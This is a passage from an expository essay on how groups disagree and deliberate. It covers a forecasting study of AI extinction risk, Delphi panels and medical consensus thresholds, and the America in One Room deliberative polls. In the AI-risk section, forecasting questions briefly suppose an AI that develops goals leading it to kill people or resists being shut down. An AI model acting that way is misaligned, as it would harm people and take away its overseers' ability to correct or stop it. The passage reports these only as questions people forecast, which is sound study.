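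The difference in timing could still matter for policy. Several sceptics found their own forecasts alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance. So the two groups seemed to largely agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, but they disagreed about how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, whether it will develop goals that lead it to kill people, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

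### What each side treats as the default

Rosenberg and colleagues thought these disagreements reflected a difference in how the two groups reason about the future in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and argued that humanity would die out only after a long series of events, each of them improbable. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, and thought that many things would have to go right for people to survive.

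An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. A sceptic lists five steps on the way to extinction and gives each a 25% chance if the earlier ones have happened, so the chance of all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A concerned person lists three things that must go right to avoid extinction and gives each a 90% chance, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases and no single estimate sounds extreme, but the answers are as far apart as the real groups' were. The sceptic may have missed other routes to extinction, and the concerned person may have missed chances to recover after a failure.

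The groups also trusted different people. Apart from the question about explosive growth, the most informative question for the sceptics was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the gap between the groups would widen more on this question than on any other.

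Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants expected people whose reasoning they trusted to change their minds only for good reasons, so the participants probably did not mean that they would simply copy their peers. In Aumann's proof, each person treats the other's probability as evidence. Here each side had little reason to do that, because it thought the other reasoned badly about this subject.

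This explanation rests on weaker evidence than the others. Rosenberg and colleagues based it mostly on participants' comments. They did not test whether the same people would disagree in the same way about a subject unrelated to AI, but they list this as something to study next.

### Objections to the study

The organisers kept the sample small, at twenty-two people, so that participants could engage deeply. To check how much the rankings depended on who happened to take part, they drew many new groups of eleven at random from their participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and ranked the questions again each time. A few of the concerned group's top cruxes stayed near the top, but the order of most of the sceptics' cruxes was largely noise.

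The organisers also picked people who were far apart, so the study can't show how a typical AI researcher or forecaster would respond to eight weeks of argument. In one way this selection makes it more striking that the participants' views moved so little. When researchers select people for extreme answers, some of those answers are usually flukes, so the group tends to give more moderate answers when asked again.

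Other objections concern the definitions. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the focus on extinction was misleading, because someone can expect AI to go extremely badly without expecting everyone to die. The organisers had partly anticipated this by also asking how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The gap was smaller but still wide: the median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%. The same reader asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that truly served their interests. If participants answered that question differently, the 405-year gap between 2045 and 2450 could partly reflect different understandings of the word.

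The METR question has a similar problem. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noted that, for models that need specialised hardware, one version of the test would be much harder than the others and would take a team of human engineers. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty. When a question asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines something that barely meets the definition. They may seem to disagree about what an event implies when they are imagining different events.

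### What events have shown since

By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But the average individual did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends.

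Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Across four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
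| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1, which is strong evidence for the experts' picture of AI progress. But a single error, such as underestimating how fast language models would improve, could have caused all four misses. In that case, the outcomes are only two to four times as likely on the experts' view.

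Most of the questions from the 2023 project resolve in 2030, but by the participants' own account, some impressive AI achievements before then should hardly change what they think about extinction. One question was whether AI would solve at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group gave it 10%. Given such a solution, the median sceptic's forecast of extinction was 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's was 20%, slightly lower than if AI solved none of the problems.

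The METR crux would matter more, but the conditions for a positive answer are strict. An evaluator would have to conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation.

So far, accuracy on short-run questions has not helped identify whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and how worried they were about long-term risks.

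Fast progress gives some sceptics a reason to reconsider, especially those who thought dangerous AI was centuries away. It gives less reason to those who already expected powerful AI this century but doubted that it would have the motive or the ability to kill anyone. Participants may also be poor at predicting what will change their forecasts. In 2023 the concerned group generally said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but within weeks three of them had lowered theirs because governments and the public were paying attention. Researchers would have to ask the same 22 people again to find out whether the past three years have changed any of their forecasts for 2100.

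## Delphi panels: anonymous rounds of expert judgement

The participants in the AI-risk project argued with the other camp on video calls, but in the Delphi method experts can influence one another without meeting. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Aumann suggested using it to exchange opinions.

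### How a panel works

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three things that go wrong when experts sit round a table. Whoever talks most has the most influence, although talking a lot has very little to do with knowing a lot. Much of the conversation serves the interests of individuals or of the group and doesn't help with the problem; Dalkey calls this "noise". And people give way to the majority. The steps of a Delphi panel are meant to prevent this:

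1. Anonymous answers. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, and nobody learns who gave which answer, so a forceful or senior person has no special influence.
2. Controlled feedback. The organiser sends everyone a summary, usually the median (the middle answer) and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. This keeps out the noise, but it also gives the organiser power over what the experts see.
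3. Repeated rounds. The experts answer again, and can keep their answers or change them. In a committee, someone who has defended a view aloud may be too embarrassed to drop it.
4. A statistical summary. The organiser takes the median of the final answers as the group's answer. The experts don't have to agree on it, so there is less reason to put pressure on anyone who differs.

### Dalkey's experiments

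To test whether this made groups more accurate, Dalkey and his colleagues ran a series of experiments in 1968. They needed questions whose answers they could look up but the panellists didn't know, so they paid university students, mostly from UCLA, to estimate figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 and the number of women marines at the end of the Second World War.

Two students' first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After the students saw the median and quartiles, their answers were much closer together. Accuracy also improved, but by much less. Across 220 questions, the group's median got more accurate on 89, got less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements. Each of the eleven groups improved on at least as many questions as it got worse on.

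Simply thinking again does not seem to explain the improvement. Dalkey had two groups answer 20 questions twice with no feedback in between. In one group, the median answer improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. In the other, it improved on four and got worse on seven.

Dalkey also compared questionnaires with discussion. Groups of five did better with questionnaires on 13 questions and better with discussion on seven, a difference that could be due to chance. He found a clearer result in Campbell's dissertation, in which students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that could work however they liked were more accurate on two. Campbell then asked all the groups to meet and discuss some of their forecasts. The discussion made seven of nine forecasts worse in the Delphi groups but improved six of nine in the others.

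Discussion had worked much better for the four-card problem, whose answer is far easier to demonstrate than an estimate of the number of telephones in Africa.

### The pull of the median

Dalkey called the students who kept their answer to a question "holdouts" and those who changed it "swingers". The holdouts tended to be more accurate from the start. If the swingers move towards the group's average, the average shifts towards the holdouts' answers and usually becomes more accurate.

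This depends on the more accurate panelists keeping their estimates. In a hypothetical example, five curators estimate how many of their museum's paintings need repair. The organiser tells them the median estimate is 110, and two of them change their answers to match it.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95 | 95 |
| Ben | 100 | 100 |
| Carla | 110 | 110 |
| David | 180 | 110 |
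| Elena | 240 | 110 |
| Mean | 145 | 105 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 145 | 15 |

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have inspected the whole collection, the other two are guessing, and the true number is 100. The error of the mean then falls from 45 to 5. Now suppose only David and Elena have looked in the storeroom, and the true number is 200. The error then rises from 55 to 95, and the curators have almost agreed on a number that is far too low. The organiser sees the same answers in both cases.

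The median in this example is 110 in both rounds, because nobody crossed it. Dalkey's medians did change, so some of his students must have moved past the median, not just towards it. He found that how far students moved depended mostly on how far they had been from the median, and more weakly on how far they had been from the truth. He could not fully explain this "pull of the true", but suggested that the feedback led people to use knowledge they had not used the first time.

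Because the pull of the median was so much stronger, agreement became a less reliable sign of accuracy. In the first round, the group's error was smaller, on average, on questions where the students' answers were close together. After feedback, equally close answers had a larger error than before, and Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. Agreement among experts who haven't seen each other's answers is therefore better evidence of accuracy than the same amount of agreement afterwards.

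Students who rated their own knowledge or confidence highly were, as a subgroup, no more accurate than the whole group. But when the whole group's average rating was higher on a question, its median answer was usually closer to the truth.

### Comparisons with averaging and discussion

Five years after Dalkey's report, RAND published a much less favourable one, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman called the conventional method "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and wanted people to stop using it until experiments had shown that it was sound.

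Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, counted the experiments in which each method was more accurate.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi were no better than averaging and each untied study were a coin toss, it would win at least 12 of 14 less than 1% of the time. If it were no better than discussion, it would win at least five of six about 11% of the time, so the evidence that it beats discussion is much weaker. These counts also ignore the size of the differences, and in Dalkey's experiments the typical gain was small.

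Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured ways of running a group. Perhaps almost any sensible structure removes the worst faults of a committee. They also warned that laboratory results are hard to generalise because the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original idea. Dalkey's students, for instance, were not experts on African telephones, and most of them saw only numbers between rounds. Experts may know more but also be more attached to their opinions.

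### Feedback of numbers and feedback of reasons

If panellists see only a median, they learn what the others think but not why. David and Elena might have kept their answers, and persuaded the other three, if they had been able to mention the storeroom. Many organisers therefore ask panellists with unusual answers to give their reasons, and circulate those reasons without names.

Sharing reasons did not improve accuracy in Dalkey's experiments. In one, students were most accurate in the second round and got worse in later rounds, when they could also read each other's reasons. He then compared a group that received reasons with one that did not, and again found no benefit. He pointed out that the students had only passed on more opinions, and that hard information might have worked better. For example, if one student had known how many telephones Egypt had, the others could have used that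 number in their calculations.

Later experiments were more encouraging. In 1996, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared forecasters who received reasons with others who saw only statistics or got no feedback. Those who received reasons changed their forecasts less, but when they did, the new forecasts tended to be more accurate. The forecasters who had been most accurate at the start also changed least, like Dalkey's holdouts. *‘More of an art than a science’?* (Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty, 2021) cites Rowe and colleagues' view that Delphi works partly because people get time to reflect and partly because they get feedback, particularly when it includes a rationale.

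In a 2011 experiment by Fergus Bolger and colleagues, however, the majority's opinion still strongly influenced forecasters who could also read the reasons behind it. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, describe an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which participants were more likely to move towards the group if they learned that over 75% of it agreed. Telling participants that a large majority agrees may therefore increase that majority.

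Small changes in the feedback can matter too, although the results are less settled. In one randomised study, experts who could see their previous answers changed them less often, but this had no detectable effect on the final level of consensus. In another experiment, patients and professionals moved closer to agreement when they saw how each group had voted, but a later randomised study did not confirm this.

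### What counts as consensus in medicine

Most of these experiments test whether a panel can estimate a number that somebody can check. Medical researchers now use Delphi panels mainly to produce agreement, for example on how to diagnose a disease or what to teach nurses. Panellists typically rate a list of statements, and the organisers declare consensus on each statement that enough panellists endorse.

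The share of panelists who must agree before a study declares consensus varies widely. Schifano and Niederberger examined 287 health studies published between 2018 and 2021 and found thresholds from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. Only 36% of the studies reported that the researchers had chosen their definition of consensus in advance. Researchers who choose it after seeing the votes can pick one that produces the consensus they want.

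Only 23% of the studies gave consensus as the reason for stopping a Delphi panel, though people often describe these panels as continuing until their members agree. In 30%, the organisers had fixed the number of rounds beforehand, and in 46% the reason was unclear.

Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023), in *How to reach agreement*, tested how much the threshold matters. They applied nine rules from published studies to the final votes of two panels on which outcomes, such as survival or time in hospital, trials should measure. One panel dealt with newborn babies in general and the other with gastroschisis, a condition in which a baby is born with its intestines outside its body. The table shows four of the rules, for ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

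| Rule for consensus | Gastroschisis: outcomes accepted, out of 87 | Newborn care: outcomes accepted, out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of participants rate it above 7 | 7 | 5 |
| In every group, over 70% rate it 7–9 and under 15% rate it 1–3 | 18 | 15 |
| Over 75% rate it 7–9 | 25 | 21 |
| Every group's median is between 7 and 9 | 39 | 44 |

The order of the outcomes was much more stable than the number accepted. Webbe and colleagues got similar rankings, especially near the top, whether they used the mean, the median or the share of high ratings. Such a panel can therefore be quite informative about which outcomes its members consider most important, even if the line between "consensus" and "no consensus" is arbitrary.

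The wording of the scale can matter as much as the threshold. *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies* (Lange, Kopkow and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey in which 87 patients awaiting knee replacements rated the same 19 treatment goals on three scales. They received no feedback, so they did not influence one another. With a threshold of 75%, 14 goals passed when patients had to call them a "main goal", 15 when they had to rate them at least 7 out of 9, and only six when they had to call them "very important" on a five-point scale. Greater strength, for example, got 79%, 93% and 61%, respectively.

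Some consensus rules also favour one answer. *Investigating depression in multiple sclerosis* (2025) required 66% of experts for consensus in favour of a statement but 75% for consensus against it. A statement would therefore have passed with 70% of the experts in favour, but 70% against would have counted as "no consensus".

### How dropouts can produce a consensus

A panel can also reach its threshold without anybody changing their mind. Suppose the threshold is 75% and 20 of 30 experts (67%) agree with a statement. If four of the ten who disagree leave before the next round and everyone else votes as before, 20 of 26 (77%) agree, and the organisers can announce a consensus.

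It would not be unusual for a panel of 30 to lose four people. In the studies that Schifano and Niederberger examined, excluding those whose panels grew, the last round had on average 19% fewer experts than the first. A 2025 panel of heart patients, in *Barriers to physical activity and patient profiling in the lifelong maintenance phase*, shrank from 26 to 13. It matters who leaves, and the review *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out. This is plausible, since they see in each round that most of the panel disagrees with them. But researchers seldom report why people left, so it's unclear how often this happens.

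Some researchers check whether a panel reached consensus because people dropped out. The protocol *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* includes inviting people back even if they missed the first round, and comparing the answers of those who left with those of people who stayed. If the answers are similar, dropout is unlikely to have created the consensus.

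When the dissenters do stay and change their votes, percentages alone can't show why. In one example from *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, 42% of respondents disagreed with a statement in the first round, 20% in the second and none in the third. They may have seen a good argument or grown tired of being in the minority.

### Reporting standards and recent studies

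In 2024, two groups of researchers published checklists of what authors should report about Delphi panels, including how they defined consensus. Both groups had used Delphi panels to write their checklists. For *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, one group recruited 72 panellists, of whom 51 completed the third round. For DELPHISTAR, published in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, the other group required 75% agreement to include an item, a threshold it had set in advance.

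Urbanelli, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, assessed 86 studies of ear, nose and throat medicine using the DELPHISTAR checklist and a separate list of possible biases. Only 26 studies had clearly kept the panellists anonymous, and only 16 had a rule for when to stop. The reviewers rated nine studies as good for reliability and three as good for complete reporting. Many of the studies predate the checklist, so the results don't show whether it has helped. Better reporting would let readers see if a study had a lenient threshold for consensus or a shrinking panel, but it wouldn't make the panellists' judgements correct.

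In *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) argue that a Delphi study has not necessarily failed if its experts still disagree. Lasting disagreement often shows where the evidence is weakest and where new research would be most useful, they argue, so authors should report it as carefully as agreement. Some already do. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* (2026), by British researchers, set a consensus threshold of 85% and listed the statements that missed it as areas of divergence.

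### When a panel needs a workable standard

Panels often try to agree on a common choice, though much of this criticism assumes they are trying to find the truth. If one trial of a treatment for newborns measures weight gain and another measures days in hospital, researchers can't combine the results, so they need a common list of outcomes. Several different lists might do, and much of the benefit comes from everyone using the same one. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* notes that people with opposing views may have to agree on a policy or on priorities even when there is plenty of evidence. Doctors also have to treat patients before the evidence is complete, and *Consensus methods for medical and health services research* defends panels as a way to use experts' insights in the meantime.

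This is a good defence of a panel that chooses a definition, a curriculum or a list of outcomes. It doesn't justify treating a vote as evidence that a drug is safe, because expert endorsement doesn't change whether the drug harms patients. Many panels rate both kinds of statement in one questionnaire and apply the same threshold.

A standard can also be better or worse for the people it affects, so it matters who is on the panel. About a quarter of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger examined included patients or others affected by the decision. Webbe and colleagues mention two projects that chose different outcomes for trials of childhood asthma. One relied on a panel of experts, while the other combined a Delphi panel with interviews of patients and parents.

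Dalkey proposed testing judgements that can't be checked against facts by putting the same questions to two similar panels and seeing whether they reach similar answers. If they don't, the result depends too much on who happened to take part. None of the 86 studies that Urbanelli and colleagues reviewed had split its panel to do this.

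## America in One Room: voters deliberate for a weekend

A deliberative poll brings ordinary citizens together and doesn't ask them to agree, whereas Delphi organisers keep experts apart and often hope they will agree. Researchers survey a random sample, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it in moderated groups, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin began exploring the method in 1988 to find out what the public would think about an issue if people could consider it in depth.

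In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought a sample of American registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares the 523 people who finished it with 844 controls who answered essentially the same questionnaires but did not attend.

### The weekend in Dallas

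Before and after the weekend, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

Everyone received briefing papers with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. A nonpartisan advisory committee and experts with opposing views had checked the papers. According to Stanford News' *Could deliberative democracy depolarize America?*, the organisers kept the words "Democrat", "Republican", "Trump" and "Obama" out of the papers and, as far as possible, out of the discussions.

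The organisers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Trained moderators tried to cover the arguments on both sides without hinting at their own views. Each group also agreed on questions for panels of experts with differing views. The groups didn't take votes or shows of hands, and participants gave their final ratings in confidential questionnaires.

### How far the two parties moved

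The researchers classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most members of each party leaned towards their party's end. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. The researchers count 19 of these changes as significant, including one where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. The control group hardly changed. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals, probably because they started closer together.

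| Proposal (average ratings, 0 to 10) | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take in fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 | 5.05 | 3.77 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 | 6.49 | 4.61 | 4.58 | 1.74 | 1.91 |

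Republican support for taking fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for the $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%. Some participants worried that a single national wage would ignore regional differences. On capital gains, neither party's average moved by more than 0.15 points.

The average Democrat and the average Republican moved in the same direction on nearly three quarters of the 26 proposals, although some of these shifts were tiny. Democrats already opposed taking fewer refugees and became more opposed, while Republicans moved much further in the same direction. Both parties also became less favourable to the minimum wage proposal. If people had been compromising out of politeness, the parties should have moved in opposite directions.

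Members of both parties might move the same way because the same argument persuaded them, but slanted briefing papers or expert panels could have the same effect. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that participants moved to the right on economic proposals and to the left on the other four topics. A slant could explain both shifts only if it changed direction with the topic.

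Most of these proposals mix questions of fact with questions of value. Someone might turn against a $15 minimum wage because they learn that it could eliminate jobs in a poor town, or because they come to care more about local control. The ratings don't distinguish between these reasons. There is also no set of correct answers to compare the ratings with, so the experiment can't show that either party moved towards the truth.

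Participants also rated how warmly they felt towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the controls' ratings stayed about the same. People with the most extreme views generally warmed the most. Ten Republicans had given extreme answers on at least 16 of the 26 proposals, and their average rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29. Members of both parties still felt much colder towards the other party than towards their own, which they rated at 66 or higher.

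### What caused the changes

Participants may have changed their answers because they learned new facts, met their opponents, had moderators who kept the discussion fair, or wanted to please the organisers. All of these influences were present at once in Dallas, so comparing participants with the controls can't separate their effects.

An earlier deliberative poll, held around New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002, separated some of them. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes how 133 residents discussed the future of the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax from new businesses. Half the groups started with the airport and half with the tax, and everyone filled in a questionnaire after the first session. By then, everyone had received the same invitation and briefing papers and had eaten dinner with their group, but each half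 had discussed only one of the issues.

J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, reports that people who had discussed tax sharing changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it did not change theirs at all. The airport session had a smaller effect, perhaps because people already knew the arguments. In the previous year, the region's most popular newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport and mentioned tax sharing only seven times.

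Written facts therefore seem to have little effect until people talk about them, perhaps because a briefing paper can't answer a particular reader's doubts as a neighbour or a chatbot can. Fishkin and colleagues cite an experiment in Tanzania that suggests the same. But each New Haven session included both a group discussion and questions to experts, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

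Contact with opponents probably explains much of the warmer feeling. Psychologists have found that contact between hostile groups works best when people meet as equals and cooperate on a common goal with the support of an institution. The Dallas groups fit this description well, since their members had to write questions together. Contact can also teach people facts. Some participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and the researchers told Stanford News that their stories had persuaded some Republicans. A story about a cousin's deportation might make a listener more sympathetic and teach them something new about how the law works.

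Human moderators do not seem to be essential. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 online deliberative poll on climate and energy in which software ran the discussions. It gave each speaker 45 seconds, prompted quiet people to contribute and intervened when anyone was uncivil. The parties again moved closer together. Neither poll included unmoderated groups for comparison, so some kind of moderation may still be necessary.

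Participants' wish to please the researchers is harder to rule out. A confidential questionnaire protects people from their group's disapproval, but they still know that the researchers will read their answers. On most policies, participants would have had trouble guessing which answer the organisers wanted, and more than 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them. The thermometer question is more vulnerable, because after three days of polite discussion someone might feel ungracious giving the other party a zero. Some of the new warmth may therefore have been politeness. The New Haven result gives some reassurance about policy views, because if people had merely wanted to seem open-minded, those who had not yet discussed tax sharing should have changed their answers too.

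### Why the groups did not become more extreme

According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization", like-minded people who discuss an issue tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Fishkin and colleagues describe two reasons he gives: people mostly hear arguments for their own side, and they adjust their opinions to match those of their friends and allies.

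To see how the first of these works, suppose there are six good arguments for a new bypass and six against. Ten supporters meet. Each knows three of the arguments in favour, and together they know all six, but they all know the same single argument against. An hour later, everyone has heard three new arguments for the bypass and no new ones against it. They are all more confident as a result, though no one has reasoned badly about what they heard.

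In Dallas, random assignment put Democrats and Republicans in the same groups. The briefing papers, moderators and experts supplied arguments that a group might not have thought of, and people had less reason to follow their allies because they never had to announce a final position. On all 26 proposals, people who started at either end of the scale moved inwards on average. Some inward movement was to be expected, since someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down, but they moved significantly more than controls who started at the same extremes.

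These results don't refute Sunstein's law, because the Dallas groups were not like-minded. To find out which feature of the design prevented polarisation, researchers would need to give the same papers and moderators to groups made up only of Democrats or only of Republicans. Discussion also doesn't always soften strong views. Fishkin and colleagues cite a 2011 study of deliberation by Magdalena Wojcieszak in which people with extreme opinions became more extreme.

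### Agreeing on what the options differ about

Discussion can make it easier for a group to decide even when its members still prefer different options. Suppose three neighbours must choose coal, gas or wind for their town's electricity.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Coal | Gas | Wind |
| Tom | Gas | Wind | Coal |
| Wes, before the discussion | Wind | Coal | Gas |
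| Wes, after the discussion | Wind | Gas | Coal |

Before the discussion, the majority votes form a cycle. Nora and Wes prefer coal to gas, Nora and Tom prefer gas to wind, and Tom and Wes prefer wind to coal. Whatever the town picks, two of the three would prefer a different option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

Wes then learns that gas is cleaner than coal but more expensive, and that wind is cleaner and more expensive still. He now sees the options as points on a single scale from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. Since he cares most about clean air, he moves gas above coal. Gas now beats both coal and wind by two votes to one. The neighbours still have three different first choices, but they agree on how the options differ, and the town can settle on gas, the middle option.

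Preferences like these are called single-peaked because everyone has a favourite point on the same scale and likes the other options less the further they are from it. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) measured how close groups come to this by finding the ordering of the options that fits the most people's rankings and calculating the share of people who fit it. For the neighbours, this share rises from two thirds to 100%. List and colleagues measured agreement on the choice itself by squaring the share of people who put each option first and adding up the squares. The neighbours score one third both before and after.

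They applied these measures to 13 issues from nine deliberative polls. The share of people whose rankings fitted a common ordering rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by an average of 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity. There was no average rise on three prominent issues: the British monarchy, an Australian republic and the New Haven airport. Agreement on the first choice increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average.

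The share of participants whose rankings fitted a common ordering rose by 15 points among those who knew the most about the issue at the end, compared with 5 points among those who knew the least. This suggests that many participants learned how the options compare, rather than just copying the ranking of a party or politician they liked.

But the rankings do not show what scale people had in mind. One neighbour might order the options by price and another by pollution, and arrive at the same order. A shared scale can also leave something out, as the list of bullet properties did in Denver. A fourth neighbour who cares mainly about who will own the power station does not fit naturally on a scale from cheap to clean.

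The finding that agreement on the choice did not generally increase in these polls is consistent with the parties moving closer on many proposals in Dallas, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose two Democrats rate a proposal 8 and two Republicans rate it 3. After a discussion, one Democrat rates it 9 and the other 3, while one Republican rates it 8 and the other 2. The gap between the party averages has fallen from 5 points to 1, yet the four people are more spread out than before. The Dallas averages show that party membership became a weaker guide to people's views on those proposals, but not necessarily that individuals agreed more.

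### What remained a year later

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. Participants' policy views had moved much of the way back, with no clear lasting effect compared with the controls. Their warmer feelings had faded too. In PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), the project team tells the public that participants' views and feelings had mostly reverted.

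People who understand a proof can often apply it to a new puzzle, but people persuaded by a good argument about the minimum wage may be swayed by what they hear next. These participants went home to their usual friends and news sources, then lived through a pandemic and a bitter presidential campaign. In their follow-up paper, Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversion doesn't undermine the poll's main purpose, which is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable if a government wants policy advice, but it offers little hope that a weekend of discussion will heal political divisions.

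One difference that did last was in presidential preference. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, while the controls favoured him by only four. Participants also followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress. Fishkin and colleagues believe that the weekend made participants more interested in politics, especially moderates who had paid little attention before.

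That explanation accounts for only part of the difference in voting. A 24-point difference in Biden's lead is equivalent to about 12 in every 100 people switching from Trump to Biden. The change in policy views during the weekend was the only part of this "civic awakening" that significantly affected whether people intended to vote for Biden, and it raised the probability that they did by only about two percentage points.

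Some of the remaining difference between participants and controls may reflect who chose to come. The participants had agreed to spend a long weekend discussing politics in Dallas, while the controls only had to answer questionnaires. The two groups started with similar scores on most political knowledge questions and similar opinions of people who disagreed with them. The researchers also used the controls' answers to predict how participants would vote, taking into account their earlier opinions of both candidates, and the predictions were wrong mainly for participants slightly left of centre. This makes it less likely that the participants were keener on Biden from the start, but people who accept such an invitation may differ in ways that the questionnaires didn't measure.

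### Later polls and the people outside the room

In the 2021 climate poll, 962 participants deliberated in 104 online groups, and another 661 people served as controls. Participants' views changed significantly compared with the controls' on 22 of the 27 most polarised questions. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from about 35% to at least 55%, and Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants. The participants who had been most sceptical of climate policies came to agree more with four statements about whether climate change is a problem. To the extent that science can settle those statements, participants' views became more accurate as well as closer together.

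A year later, before the 2022 midterm elections, participants who cared about climate change were much more likely than other participants to want a Democratic Congress. In the control group, how much people cared about climate change made hardly any difference. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* also tested crime, which the participants had not discussed, and found that how much people cared about it was linked to their preference for Congress in the same way in both groups. The discussion therefore seems to have had a lasting effect on how people connected climate change with their vote.

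In 2023 the organisers held an online poll on reforms to American democracy. NORC, which recruited the participants, reports in *America in One Room* that 582 registered voters took part. In Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, the organisers report that Republicans became more supportive of restoring voting rights to people with felony convictions, and Democrats of paper records and random audits of ballots. The share of participants who said they respected their opponents' point of view rose from 57% to 75%. But the parties remained far apart on the Electoral College, which did not surprise Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, because they have opposing interests there. Better arguments may have little effect when people already know which answer helps their side win.

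The researchers interviewed 1,032 people for a deliberative poll in New Haven, but only 133 came, even though participants received $200 for completing the weekend. Those who came were somewhat better educated than those who didn't and more likely to live in New Haven itself, but similar in income, gender and race.

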